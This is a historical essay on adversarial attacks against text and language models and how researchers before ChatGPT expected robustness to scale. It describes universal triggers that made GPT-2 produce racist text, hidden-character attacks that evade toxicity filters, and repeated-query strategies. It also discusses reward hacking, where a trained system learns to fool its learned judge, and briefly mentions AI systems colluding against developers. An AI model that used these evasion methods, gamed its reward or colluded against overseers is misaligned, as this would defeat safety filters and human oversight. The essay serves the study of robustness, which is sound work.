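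Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement to preserve meaning and looked for a short sequence of tokens that would work when added to any text. Image researchers had already found single perturbations that worked on many pictures. For a trigger s, the attacker's problem is:

minimise over s: the average over texts t of L(s followed by t, target)

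The search starts with a meaningless trigger, such as "the" repeated. It computes gradients over a batch of texts, ranks replacements with the HotFlip formula, and repeats. Because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for a chosen target, the best swaps have the most negative scores.

Adding three words to positive reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In systems that decide whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where it did follow. Accuracy fell just as far in one system that was not used in the search for that word.

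Wallace and colleagues traced that result to the training data, in which some words appear much more often with one label than with the others. Adding the words most strongly associated with a label, without any gradient search, reduced one system's accuracy to between 1.45% and 3.77%. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that year about non-robust features, although the patterns here are visible words.

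The experiment on GPT-2 came closest to an attack on a chat model. GPT-2 continues the text a user gives it. Wallace and colleagues wanted it to write racist text whatever the user had written, so they searched for a trigger that made a set of racist statements more likely. Thirty statements of about ten words each were enough. The trigger they found had six tokens and read as nonsense.

They generated and read 100 samples from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and judged 98% to be racial or offensive and 63% to contain an explicitly racist statement. Part of the trigger named a racial group, so they also tried that word alone, and only 2% of samples were explicitly racist. The full trigger worked nearly as well on a 345-million-parameter version that they hadn't used to find it, producing explicit racism in 58% of samples, in more fluent prose.

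*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that worked against classifiers and looked natural to people, which makes them harder to notice than nonsense. Wallace and colleagues also warned that attackers could share universal triggers with people who had no access to a model's weights.

### Characters that readers cannot see

Visible misspellings reveal an attack, and *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) noted that a simple spell checker could defend against them. Other researchers looked for changes that a reader would miss. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) describes attacks that replace characters with similar-looking ones, and *Fall of Giants* (2021) used zero-width characters against commercial text services.

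In *Bad Characters* (2021), two months after *Fall of Giants*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues tested four kinds of hidden change to text. An attacker could insert invisible characters, replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, store text in a different order from the one on the screen, or add characters followed by a backspace. They chose where to put the changes with an evolutionary search, which started with random placements, combined them over several rounds and kept those that did the most damage. The search needed only the model's outputs.

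Boucher and colleagues attacked eight models, including commercial services from Google and Microsoft and an open-source toxicity detector from IBM, across five tasks. One hidden change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and three could break most of them. In one case, a detector's toxicity rating for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Attacks built against Google's translation service also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa.

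Not every attack worked on every model. Invisible characters alone had no effect on IBM's toxicity detector, or on the models that identified names and emotions. Their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may have discarded the characters, or the training data may have contained them.

The most general defence converted the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. It stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks on a translation model, and most of those that used lookalike characters. It also lowered the translation-quality score on ordinary text by 6.2%.

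Boucher and colleagues, who included Papernot, made one of the broadest predictions about text models before ChatGPT. They wrote that any machine-learning model that accepts text from users was "theoretically vulnerable" to attacks that exploit the way computers store text, unless its developers restricted the input. The prediction applies to chat models, but it doesn't cover whether a model will refuse a harmful request.

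Later evidence partly supports the prediction. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular language models recognise many lookalike characters but miss some that people read easily. Smaller classifiers remain more vulnerable. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing 20% of characters with lookalikes cut the detection rate of a detector for AI-written text from 100% to 59%.

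### Was text harder to attack than images?

Many researchers thought adversarial examples were harder to create for text than for images. Zhao, Dua and Singh wrote in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the usual perturbations did not apply to complicated domains such as language. Boucher and colleagues called adversarial examples "inherently harder to craft" for text because language is discrete, even though they had found a way around the problem.

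One reason is that an attacker cannot follow the gradient freely. If the 10,000 word vectors in Papernot's classifier pointed in random directions, the best available word swap would raise the loss only about a third as much per unit of distance as a free move along the gradient. Real word vectors are not random, but the estimate suggests that having to use real words makes an attack less efficient but not impossible.

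Text models also have fewer possible inputs than image models. Athalye's program could set each of the cat picture's 268,203 values to any of five levels, which allows about 10^187,000 pictures. A text of 1,000 tokens, each chosen from 100,000, allows 10^5,000. But nobody can try every input in either case, so having fewer possible inputs does not by itself protect a model.

Having to preserve meaning limits an attacker's options much more. An attacker who may replace exactly five words in a 100-word review, with ten acceptable substitutes for each, has about 7.5 trillion possibilities, while twenty freely chosen tokens allow 10^100. Meaning is also difficult to check automatically. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that an Lp norm is a good stand-in for what people notice in images, but that it is harder to ensure a text change goes unnoticed.

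*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks on text classifiers and found that most fooled their targets, but often with unnatural language that did not properly preserve the original label. Some apparent successes therefore did not count under the rules of the standard game. If a changed word makes a negative review positive, a classifier that changes its answer to positive is correct.

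Attacks could still fool text models while preserving the text's meaning. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) used an evolutionary search to swap words in film reviews and sentence pairs. People still labelled the altered text correctly, but otherwise accurate models did not, and adversarial training gave no protection. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, still describe text classifiers as vulnerable to such swaps.

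The counterargument is that a text attacker often has no reason to stay close to an original. The results above fit this view. Word swaps under strict limits fooled a sentiment classifier on 2% of reviews, while three unrestricted words made another sentiment classifier wrong on most positive reviews. The models and methods differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Jia and Liang's experiment used the same systems for both of its attacks, and ten words of gibberish did far more damage than a grammatical sentence, although the gibberish attack also had access to the systems' probabilities. Text seems to have been harder to attack mainly when attackers accepted the restrictions used in image attacks.

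### Small changes to word vectors

Another way to deal with discrete text was to leave the words alone and change the vectors inside the model. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this during training. For each text, they computed the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct label and shifted the word vectors by

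r = −ε × g / ‖g‖

Miyato and colleagues moved the word vectors a distance ε in the direction that makes the correct label less likely, at least for small moves. They then trained the model to give the correct label anyway. They had first rescaled the vectors to a standard size, because the model could otherwise have made ε insignificant by learning very large vectors.

The purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary text. A related version, which also trained the model to keep its predictions stable on unlabelled reviews, reduced the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. All the adversarial versions did better than adding random noise. The shifted vectors did not correspond to real words, and an attacker presumably could not access that layer of the model. Miyato and colleagues therefore wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary".

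Their caution was justified, because HotFlip still succeeded 87.43% of the time against a character-level model trained with Ebrahimi and colleagues' adaptation of the method, compared with 69.32% after training on real character swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues called the shifted vectors "pseudo-adversarial" examples. Miyato and colleagues' paper is evidence that Goodfellow was thinking about language models' components in 2016, but it contains no prediction that adversarial training would protect them.

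### Easier to defend, harder to evaluate

Researchers were still discussing the difference between text and images after they had begun attacking chat models. After the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Adam Gleave, founder of the AI safety group FAR.AI, noted that some people expected text to be easier to defend and asked Carlini how optimistic he was.

Carlini agreed that text might be much easier to defend because it has fewer possible inputs, but worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked. Carlini could judge a defence for image models in two days, but thought no one knew how to do the same for a language model.

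The talk gives two reasons why language models are harder to attack than image models. First, an image attacker can aim for a wrong label, but nobody has a formula that equals 1 when a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Attackers can instead try to make the model more likely to begin its reply with agreement, but if that fails, another prompt may work. Second, attackers have to search over discrete tokens, so they can't apply ordinary gradient descent directly.

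A failed attack on a text model is weak evidence that the model is secure, because the search may have been poor. For example, HotFlip found 41 successful word swaps with one method under one set of restrictions, and that method may have missed many more.

### No model in these experiments had learned to refuse

Most of the targets were classifiers, translators or question-answering systems, and an attack succeeded if it made the system produce the wrong output. GPT-2 could write almost anything, but its developers had not trained it to refuse harmful requests, so the trigger from Wallace and colleagues made racist text much more common without having to overcome a refusal.

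It was still unclear whether training a model to refuse would remove such triggers or only make them harder to find, and whether an attacker could get a useful answer to a particular harmful question. Wallace and colleagues had set an easier target. They expected no single trigger to force one exact output, because a good language model continues the user's text, so they accepted any output similar in content to their examples.

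The toxicity detectors in *Bad Characters* come closest to a safety measure, since a platform can use one to block abusive messages. Fooling a detector gets a message past the filter, but it does not show that the same hidden characters would make a chat model write something its developers had trained it to withhold.

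## Did researchers expect larger models to be harder to fool?

Many did, provided that developers also trained the models to resist attack. From 2017, experiments on images suggested that robust models had to be larger and train on more data, and a 2021 theorem gave a rough estimate of how much larger. Language models were growing quickly, so these results gave reason to hope that they would become more robust. But size had so far made the largest models of 2021 little harder to fool.

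### Bigger networks

Mądry's group gave a geometric argument that robust classifiers may need larger networks. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images of different classes, but a robust one must also keep its boundary out of a small box around each image, because the attacker can move the image anywhere in that box. The resulting boundary is more complicated, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

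To test whether larger models were harder to fool, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny digit classifier and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but when trained against strong attacks, they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned to classify attacked images, and attacks built against other models fooled them less often. Mądry and colleagues expected still larger networks to improve on the 46% accuracy they had achieved on colour photographs under attack.

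Krakovna (2017) shared this optimism in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, a conference report for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Krakovna noted that researchers had extended adversarial training to bigger models and datasets, and that the bigger models resisted attacks better. Krakovna thought attackers were still ahead, but that the defence side was "starting to catch up".

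By 2019 it was a common view that larger models were harder to fool. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) states that "it is believed" that larger networks gain more from adversarial training, and reports that using larger versions of one standard network raised both accuracy and robustness by roughly 4%. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disagrees, because in its experiments larger networks resisted attacks that follow the gradient of the usual loss, but not a different attack designed by Carlini and Wagner. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore have come from testing with weak attacks.

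### More data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave another reason why robust models were so hard to train. A model could learn to resist attacks on its training images but resist attacks on new images much less well. Under attack, Mądry's network for colour photographs classified nearly all its training images correctly, but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified 87% of new images correctly.

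Schmidt and colleagues studied the problem in a simple model with two classes. Each input is a list of d numbers:

x = y × v + noise

Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and v is a fixed list of numbers whose typical size is 1. The noise in each number can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

A single labelled example is enough to build a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. The classifier is linear, and its weights are the example multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal adds up to about d, while most of the noise cancels out.

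However, the weights also contain the noise from that one example, which an attacker can exploit. As in Goodfellow's linear explanation, the tiny changes add up: moving every number by ε can shift the total by roughly ε × d × d^(1/4). This is enough to overwhelm the signal once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). The defender can average n examples to shrink the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and the attack then fails once n reaches about

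ε² × √d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm given fewer than about ε² × √d / log d examples produces a classifier that does little better under attack than a coin flip. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as much data as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The value of √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

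These figures are only illustrative, because real images are not clouds of random noise around two points. Schmidt and colleagues also found an exception, in which every number in the input is either +1 or −1. A classifier can then erase small changes by rounding each number to the nearest allowed value, so robustness needs little extra data. Handwritten digits are almost pure black and white, which helps explain why they were much easier to defend than photographs.

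Labelling hundreds of times as many images would have been extremely expensive. In May 2019, two groups independently showed that most of the extra images did not need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 more images, and then ran adversarial training on the combined set. The first classifier was easy to fool but accurate enough on normal images to provide the labels. Adversarial training could then teach the new model to give the same answer when an image was slightly altered.

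The table shows their results on new CIFAR-10 images, with an ε of eight brightness steps out of 255.

| Training method | Extra images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES, a later form of adversarial training | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Carmon's method | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
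| Ordinary training on the same images and machine-made labels | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row is the most relevant to language models. Half a million extra images made the ordinary classifier the most accurate of the four on normal images but gave it no resistance to attacks. Extra data improved resistance only when the model also trained on attacks.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, got similar results at DeepMind. Unlabelled images gave them more than 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have. They also tested their models with a stronger attack and raised the best accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 from 52.58% to 56.30%.

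This was encouraging for anyone who planned to train on the web, where unlabelled data is plentiful. But in the theoretical part of their paper, Carmon and colleagues found that if only a tenth of the unlabelled data is relevant to the task, the model needs ten times as many relevant examples, and so a hundred times as much data in total. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more training data can also lower a robust model's accuracy on ordinary test data.

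### How many parameters does robustness need?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave the strongest theoretical argument for expecting larger models to be harder to fool. Their theorem is about smoothness, measured by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a model gives a cat picture a score of +1, and any score below 0 means "dog". If the Lipschitz constant is 1, an attacker has to move the picture a distance of at least 1 to change the label. If it is 388, a distance of 0.0026 might be enough.

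The theorem is about a model with p parameters that fits n training points, each with d dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it states that

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n × d / p)

A model with about as many parameters as training points can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit change in input) must be at least about √d, where d is the number of values in each input. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388. Lowering the constant to about 1 requires roughly n × d parameters, where n is the number of training points.

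The proof depends on a property called isoperimetry, which many distributions in high dimensions have. It means that a smooth function stays close to its average value almost everywhere. If the training labels are random, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant K. It cannot be close to +1 on one large part of the space and close to −1 on another. At least one of those parts has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/K²).
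2. The chance that this function fits n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/K²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions.
4. The chance that any of them fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/K²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/K², which rearranges to the formula above.

Real labels are not completely random, but the theorem only requires them to contain some noise. It applies to models that fit the data more closely than that noise should allow.

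Bubeck and Sellke then compared the theorem with real datasets, in a discussion they called "highly speculative". They replaced the number of pixels with a smaller "effective dimension", because images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. For the 60,000 handwritten digits, they estimated that a robust model needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters. The accuracy of Mądry's digit networks under attack had jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The estimate was above the size at which accuracy jumped, but its lower end fell within the range where accuracy was still improving. An estimate based only on the number of images would be about 60,000 parameters, which is below that range.

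ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has about 14 million images with roughly 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the effective dimension was about a hundred times smaller than 200,000, and so estimated that a robust network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The networks then being trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke raised the "tantalizing possibility" that the only reason no robust ImageNet models existed was that networks were still too small.

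The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke mention another study that put it at about 40 for ImageNet, which makes n × d only about 560 million, and networks of that size already existed. Bubeck and Sellke had reasons to doubt that such measurements suited their theorem, but the gap between 560 million and 100 billion shows that the theorem was little help in predicting when robust models would arrive.

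### Why size is not enough

The theorem also shows only that small models cannot be smooth. A model with n × d parameters could be smooth, and Bubeck and Sellke describe one that stores every training point. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth solution, because a large network can also represent many rough ones that fit the data equally well. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) describes the theorem as predicting only the "potential existence" of a smooth fit.

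A smooth fit to the training data also doesn't ensure correct answers on new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between the two an open problem. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, a number of parameters proportional to the number of training examples alone may be enough for a smooth fit when the data lacks the isoperimetry property. Developers can also avoid the need for extra parameters by stopping training before the model fits the noise.

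Theorists have since extended the law to settings closer to language modelling. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a version that covers common classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and training samples that depend on each other. But it is unclear what the law implies for a chat model. If each of 10¹² training tokens counted as a data point with an effective dimension of 100, a smooth model would need 10¹⁴ parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3. However, a model trained only once on most of its text may never fit that text closely enough for the law to apply. Smoothness around existing text would also offer only limited protection, because a jailbreaker can write an entirely new prompt.

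### Had the large models of 2021 become more robust?

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Tramèr, Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li cited these results by Mądry, Schmidt, Carmon, Uesato and Bubeck, and concluded that foundation models were "uniquely positioned to benefit" because of their size and the amount of data they trained on. They also thought that applications built from a robust foundation model could inherit its robustness. This is one of the clearest statements before ChatGPT that scale might help models resist attack, though they did not predict that anyone would use scale this way.

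Tramèr and colleagues also wrote that existing foundation models had so far gained little robustness to worst-case attacks. They cited the triggers that Wallace and colleagues had found for GPT-2, and Stanislav Fort's work on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with written descriptions.

CLIP was a good test of whether general competence makes a model hard to fool, because it coped unusually well with distribution shift, meaning differences between training data and later data that arise without an attacker. CLIP and ResNet-50, a standard network, both scored 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 35 points higher on sketches of the same objects.

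CLIP was easy to fool. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort attacked it within about a week of its release in 2021 and typically needed fewer than 100 gradient steps. The altered images also matched other descriptions similar in meaning to the one Fort had targeted. In a second post, *Pixels still beat text*, Fort put a sticker with the word "bird" on a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a bird. Small changes to the pixels then made CLIP classify the image as a frog, despite the sticker.

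The sticker worked because CLIP had learned to read, which gave it a weakness that ordinary image classifiers mostly lacked. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) later confirmed that CLIP was extremely vulnerable to added text. It also attributed CLIP's weakness against pixel attacks to training without adversarial examples, which fits Carmon's finding that extra data without adversarial training gave no resistance.

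Tramèr and colleagues were more hopeful about defending against attackers with limited computing power or few queries. They thought resistance to distribution shift might make such attacks harder in practice, even if an attacker with full access could still succeed. A member of the public using ChatGPT is a limited attacker in this sense, with no access to the model's weights or gradients. But people can also write persuasive instructions, and the passage covered only whether an attacker could find a damaging input in a few attempts.

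### Superhuman Go programs

The large models of 2021 still made many ordinary mistakes, so it was possible that attacks would stop working once models became good enough. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this idea on the board game Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it had learned by playing against itself and so had faced an opponent trying to win throughout its training.

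They trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and first played against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's weights. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while the attacker was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this, a new attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo can examine many possible continuations before each move, each counted as a "visit". The table shows how often the attackers won, from the paper's expanded 2023 version.

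| Attack | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early ending | none | 99.9% |
| Ring capture | none | 100% |
| Ring capture | 4,096 visits (already superhuman) | 95.7% |
| Ring capture | 10 million visits | 72% |

The attackers played Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat them. Human experts could learn the ring attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Adversarial training did not remove the weakness.

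Wang and colleagues concluded that improving a system's average performance would not by itself make it secure. Their results support this, although KataGo did become harder to beat when it searched more. A Go program is very different from a language model, but the experiment removed one reason for optimism, the idea that attacks work only because models are not yet competent enough.

### A forecast that researchers could score

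Most statements about scale were too vague to check. Some that could be checked came from a forecasting contest that Steinhardt's research group set up in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores that AI models would reach by the end of June 2022 on four tests, including accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

| Test | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |
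| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Robustness was the only area where progress was slower than predicted. The result was slightly below the forecast but within the range the forecasters had considered possible, whereas the two language results were far outside it. Steinhardt found the pattern somewhat worrying because capabilities were advancing quickly while a safety property was advancing slowly.

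The contest is limited evidence here because it measured the expectations of professional forecasters, not robustness researchers, and its robustness test used small photographs. But it suggests that informed people in 2021 expected steady progress on robustness, and that actual progress was slightly less than they expected. The best models could still be fooled on a third of the images, five years after Mądry and colleagues had written that secure networks were within reach.

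### Did safety researchers assume capability would be enough?

In March 2023, Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the safety community had often assumed robustness would be "solved naturally" as systems became more capable and general. They gave no survey or list of names to support this. They knew the community well but were arguing against the assumption, so their essay is better evidence that some researchers held this belief than that most did.

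Their own view was more pessimistic. As far as they knew, no machine-learning system that did anything non-trivial had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They pointed to KataGo as evidence that superhuman skill does not make a system robust, and to a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues in which a language model remained exploitable after extensive adversarial training. They also cited evidence that robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. If developers must give up some capability to gain robustness, the most capable models at any time may be among the easier ones to attack.

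They did not rule out that capability would help. For example, training on large general datasets before a specific task had made image classifiers more robust. They also thought a system that was both general and as capable as a person might be naturally robust. They gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI became powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. By "solved" they meant only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe.

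These odds were given after ChatGPT's release, so they aren't evidence of what researchers expected before it, but they show how much less optimistic some specialists had become since 2017.

Before ChatGPT, there was little evidence on whether size alone made language models harder to fool. The GPT-2 trigger worked slightly less often on a version of the model three times as large, but Wallace and colleagues had built it for the smaller version, so the difference may only reflect imperfect transfer. Comparing successive chat models does not isolate the effect of size either, because developers usually change the safety training at the same time.

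## How did research agendas describe the problem?

Between 2016 and 2022, members of this community wrote several research agendas listing the safety and security problems they wanted others to work on. The agendas covered most parts of a jailbreak, including malicious users, careful prompting and safeguards that attackers can fool. But the researchers treated these parts as separate problems, and their examples of fooled safeguards mostly involved malware detectors, face recognition and images. None of the agendas described a user getting a chat model to answer a request that its developers had trained it to refuse.

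### Accidents before attacks

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, which they defined as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because its quickest route went through it, or shut its eyes because its designers had rewarded it for seeing no mess. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or use methods from one workplace in another where they were dangerous. Its designers also might not have time to check its work properly.

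Attackers were mostly outside this scope. Amodei and colleagues listed "security" and "abuse" as separate related topics. Security covers attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling face recognition. Abuse covers attacks that use a system the attacker controls, such as a program trained to break into websites. Jailbreaking has elements of both, because the attacker fools a legitimate system in order to use it for harm.

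The paper does mention a language model that might produce offensive text. Amodei and colleagues gave this as an example of distribution shift, alongside a classifier that confidently makes a wrong medical diagnosis. In their example, the model wrongly treats its own text as acceptable, and nobody is trying to make it misbehave. They also thought that systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, usually had less potential for harm than systems that control machinery.

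In 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers divided AI safety into specification (defining what a system should do), robustness (making it keep doing so under disturbance or attack) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). Attacks clearly belonged under robustness, but a jailbreak can also expose a poor specification if the developers never settled which requests the model should refuse.

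### Attackers who repeat what works

Goodfellow paid much more attention to attackers. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow listed several ways to attack a machine-learning system besides fooling it with an input, such as corrupting its training data or copying the model by querying it. The list included language models because researchers had recovered social security numbers from one. Goodfellow treated that as a different problem from adversarial examples.

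In the lecture, Goodfellow also calculated when a defence is worth using. One defence for ImageNet classifiers made them less accurate on ordinary images, so it was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs. That threshold implies that the defence gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy on attacked images for each point it lost on ordinary ones. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is unrealistic for a chat model that might give someone instructions for a weapon. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%.

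The following year, Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that researchers were neglecting a simple kind of attack. An attacker sends ordinary images to a classifier until it gets one wrong, then sends that image again and again. If the classifier's normal error rate is r and the attacker sends m images, the error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m

because the attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. A classifier with a 2% error rate would last about 50 tries. Over 10,000 images, it would get 99.51% wrong, counting the first mistake.

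Adversarial training does not help here, because it generally leaves the error rate on ordinary images unchanged or slightly higher. Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues had described the same attack in 2018. According to Goodfellow, their paper recommended making fewer mistakes overall, but this would not be enough. To keep the error rate under attack to 5% over 10,000 images, the classifier could make only about one mistake per 10,000 ordinary images. That is probably impossible for many tasks, because some inputs are ambiguous.

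Making the model's answers random does not solve the problem either. If the model's most likely answer to even one input is wrong, an attacker can keep sending that input and succeed at least half the time. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, and a jailbreaker may need only one harmful answer. A prompt that works 5% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 60 independent attempts.

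Goodfellow therefore proposed models that keep changing after release, so that an input that succeeds one day may fail the next. This would be difficult because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a working model, so developers normally stop training before release. The paper called for research and did not offer a defence ready for real use.

Its two main examples show when such attacks are practical. Someone trying to get past face recognition at a guarded door risks arrest with every failed attempt, while someone testing fake political images against a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts at no risk. Any damaging image that gets through will do, and the attacker can then spread it widely. Jailbreaking a public chat model is much more like the second case, which Goodfellow described well, though for image detectors. Failed prompts have few consequences, many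 different answers may be useful, and people can share the prompts that work.

### Malware detectors and bomb instructions

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was the most detailed agenda. Two of its four authors, Steinhardt and Schulman, had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Unlike that earlier paper, it included a separate section on attackers, under robustness.

Hendrycks and colleagues began that section with neural networks that detect intruders or malware, which fail if an attacker can disguise either one. They noted that most research concerned Lp attacks, and suggested that researchers "avoid focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification". A malicious program can evade a detector without resembling a particular harmless program, and someone uploading copyrighted pictures can rotate or distort them. They therefore suggested that researchers also study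 attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not anticipated.

They also suggested defences that might work outside the standard game. A self-driving car has several cameras, so it could check whether they agree. A defence could adapt while in use, much as Goodfellow had proposed. If attackers can only query a system, without seeing its internals, it might be practical to defend against those who make few or no queries.

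ChatGPT was later available in this way, so the last suggestion applies to it. But limiting each user's queries would help much less when many users can try prompts and share the results. The robustness section does not discuss language models, and its advice to look beyond small perturbations is about detectors and images.

The agenda comes closest to describing a jailbreak in a different section, on monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that large models often had abilities their designers did not know about. GPT-3 had learned some arithmetic without specific training in it, and users of an image-generating system had discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. They wrote that future models might easily produce harmful content, such as instructions for building bombs, "when prompted carefully".

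This accurately described what people would later try to get from chat models. But the concern was that developers might not know the model could produce it until careful prompting revealed the ability, as the Unreal Engine phrase had done. With jailbreaks, by contrast, the developers often know the model can write the instructions and have trained it not to.

Their proposed solutions come closer. They wanted large research groups to test models for dangerous abilities, such as producing illegal content, and then prevent or remove the ones they found. They warned that it might be hard to tell whether an ability was really gone or "merely obfuscated or just removed partially". That warning fits refusal training, because a model that refuses may still be able to produce the answer. It was a reason to keep trying new prompts after a model had started refusing.

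The monitoring part of the agenda also covers deliberate misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues expected people to use AI for social manipulation, cyberattacks and research on new weapons. They thought malicious users would keep inventing new methods, since familiar ones are easier to spot, and might use AI to avoid detection. They proposed an anomaly detector, a program that identifies unusual activity, switches the system to a safe mode and alerts a person. Such a program can miss harmful requests that look ordinary and flag unusual ones that are harmless.

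Chatbots appear in the part on alignment, where the authors suggest that research on controlling generated text could make them friendly and honest. The authors do not connect this to the possibility that users would try to undo the training.

### Why learned rewards must withstand attack

The agendas also connected adversarial examples to advanced AI through a case in which the attacker is the system that developers are training. Nobody can write a formula for a clean office or a helpful answer, so developers may train a neural network to score results, then train a second system to get high scores from it. If the network can be fooled, the second system may learn to fool it instead of doing the task well.

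In 2016, Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples mainly in connection with reward hacking, which is when a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Hendrycks and colleagues developed this connection in 2021, arguing that a system optimising a learned measure of human values has an incentive to find the measure's errors, so developers should make learned rewards robust and regularly test them for loopholes.

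A simple calculation shows why a judge can seem accurate and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose its score for each action is

score = true value + error

and every action has the same true value. The errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In an ordinary test, the judge appears unbiased. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of 100 actions will pick one that the judge overrates by about 2.5 on average. If it can choose from a million, the average error rises to about 4.9. A more thorough search finds larger mistakes, even though the judge has not changed. Real errors are not independent in this way, and a neural network may have a few far larger ones.

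Amodei and colleagues suggested reducing reward hacking by using adversarial training, capping the reward, or combining several rewards so that a system would have to exploit all of them. They also suggested training a second agent to look for situations that score highly but that people dislike. They warned that resistance to adversarial examples would address only part of reward hacking, because a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could still close its eyes, however good its vision was.

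Hendrycks returned to the argument in a co-written 2022 essay on open problems in existential risk from AI, meaning risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The essay argues that if a model of human values were fully robust, it should be safe for another AI to optimise. Full robustness was a long way off. No model had reached human-level robustness even on handwritten digits, and general improvements in AI barely increased robustness. The essay also records the objection that two intelligent systems might cooperate against their developers, in which case making one harder to fool would not matter.

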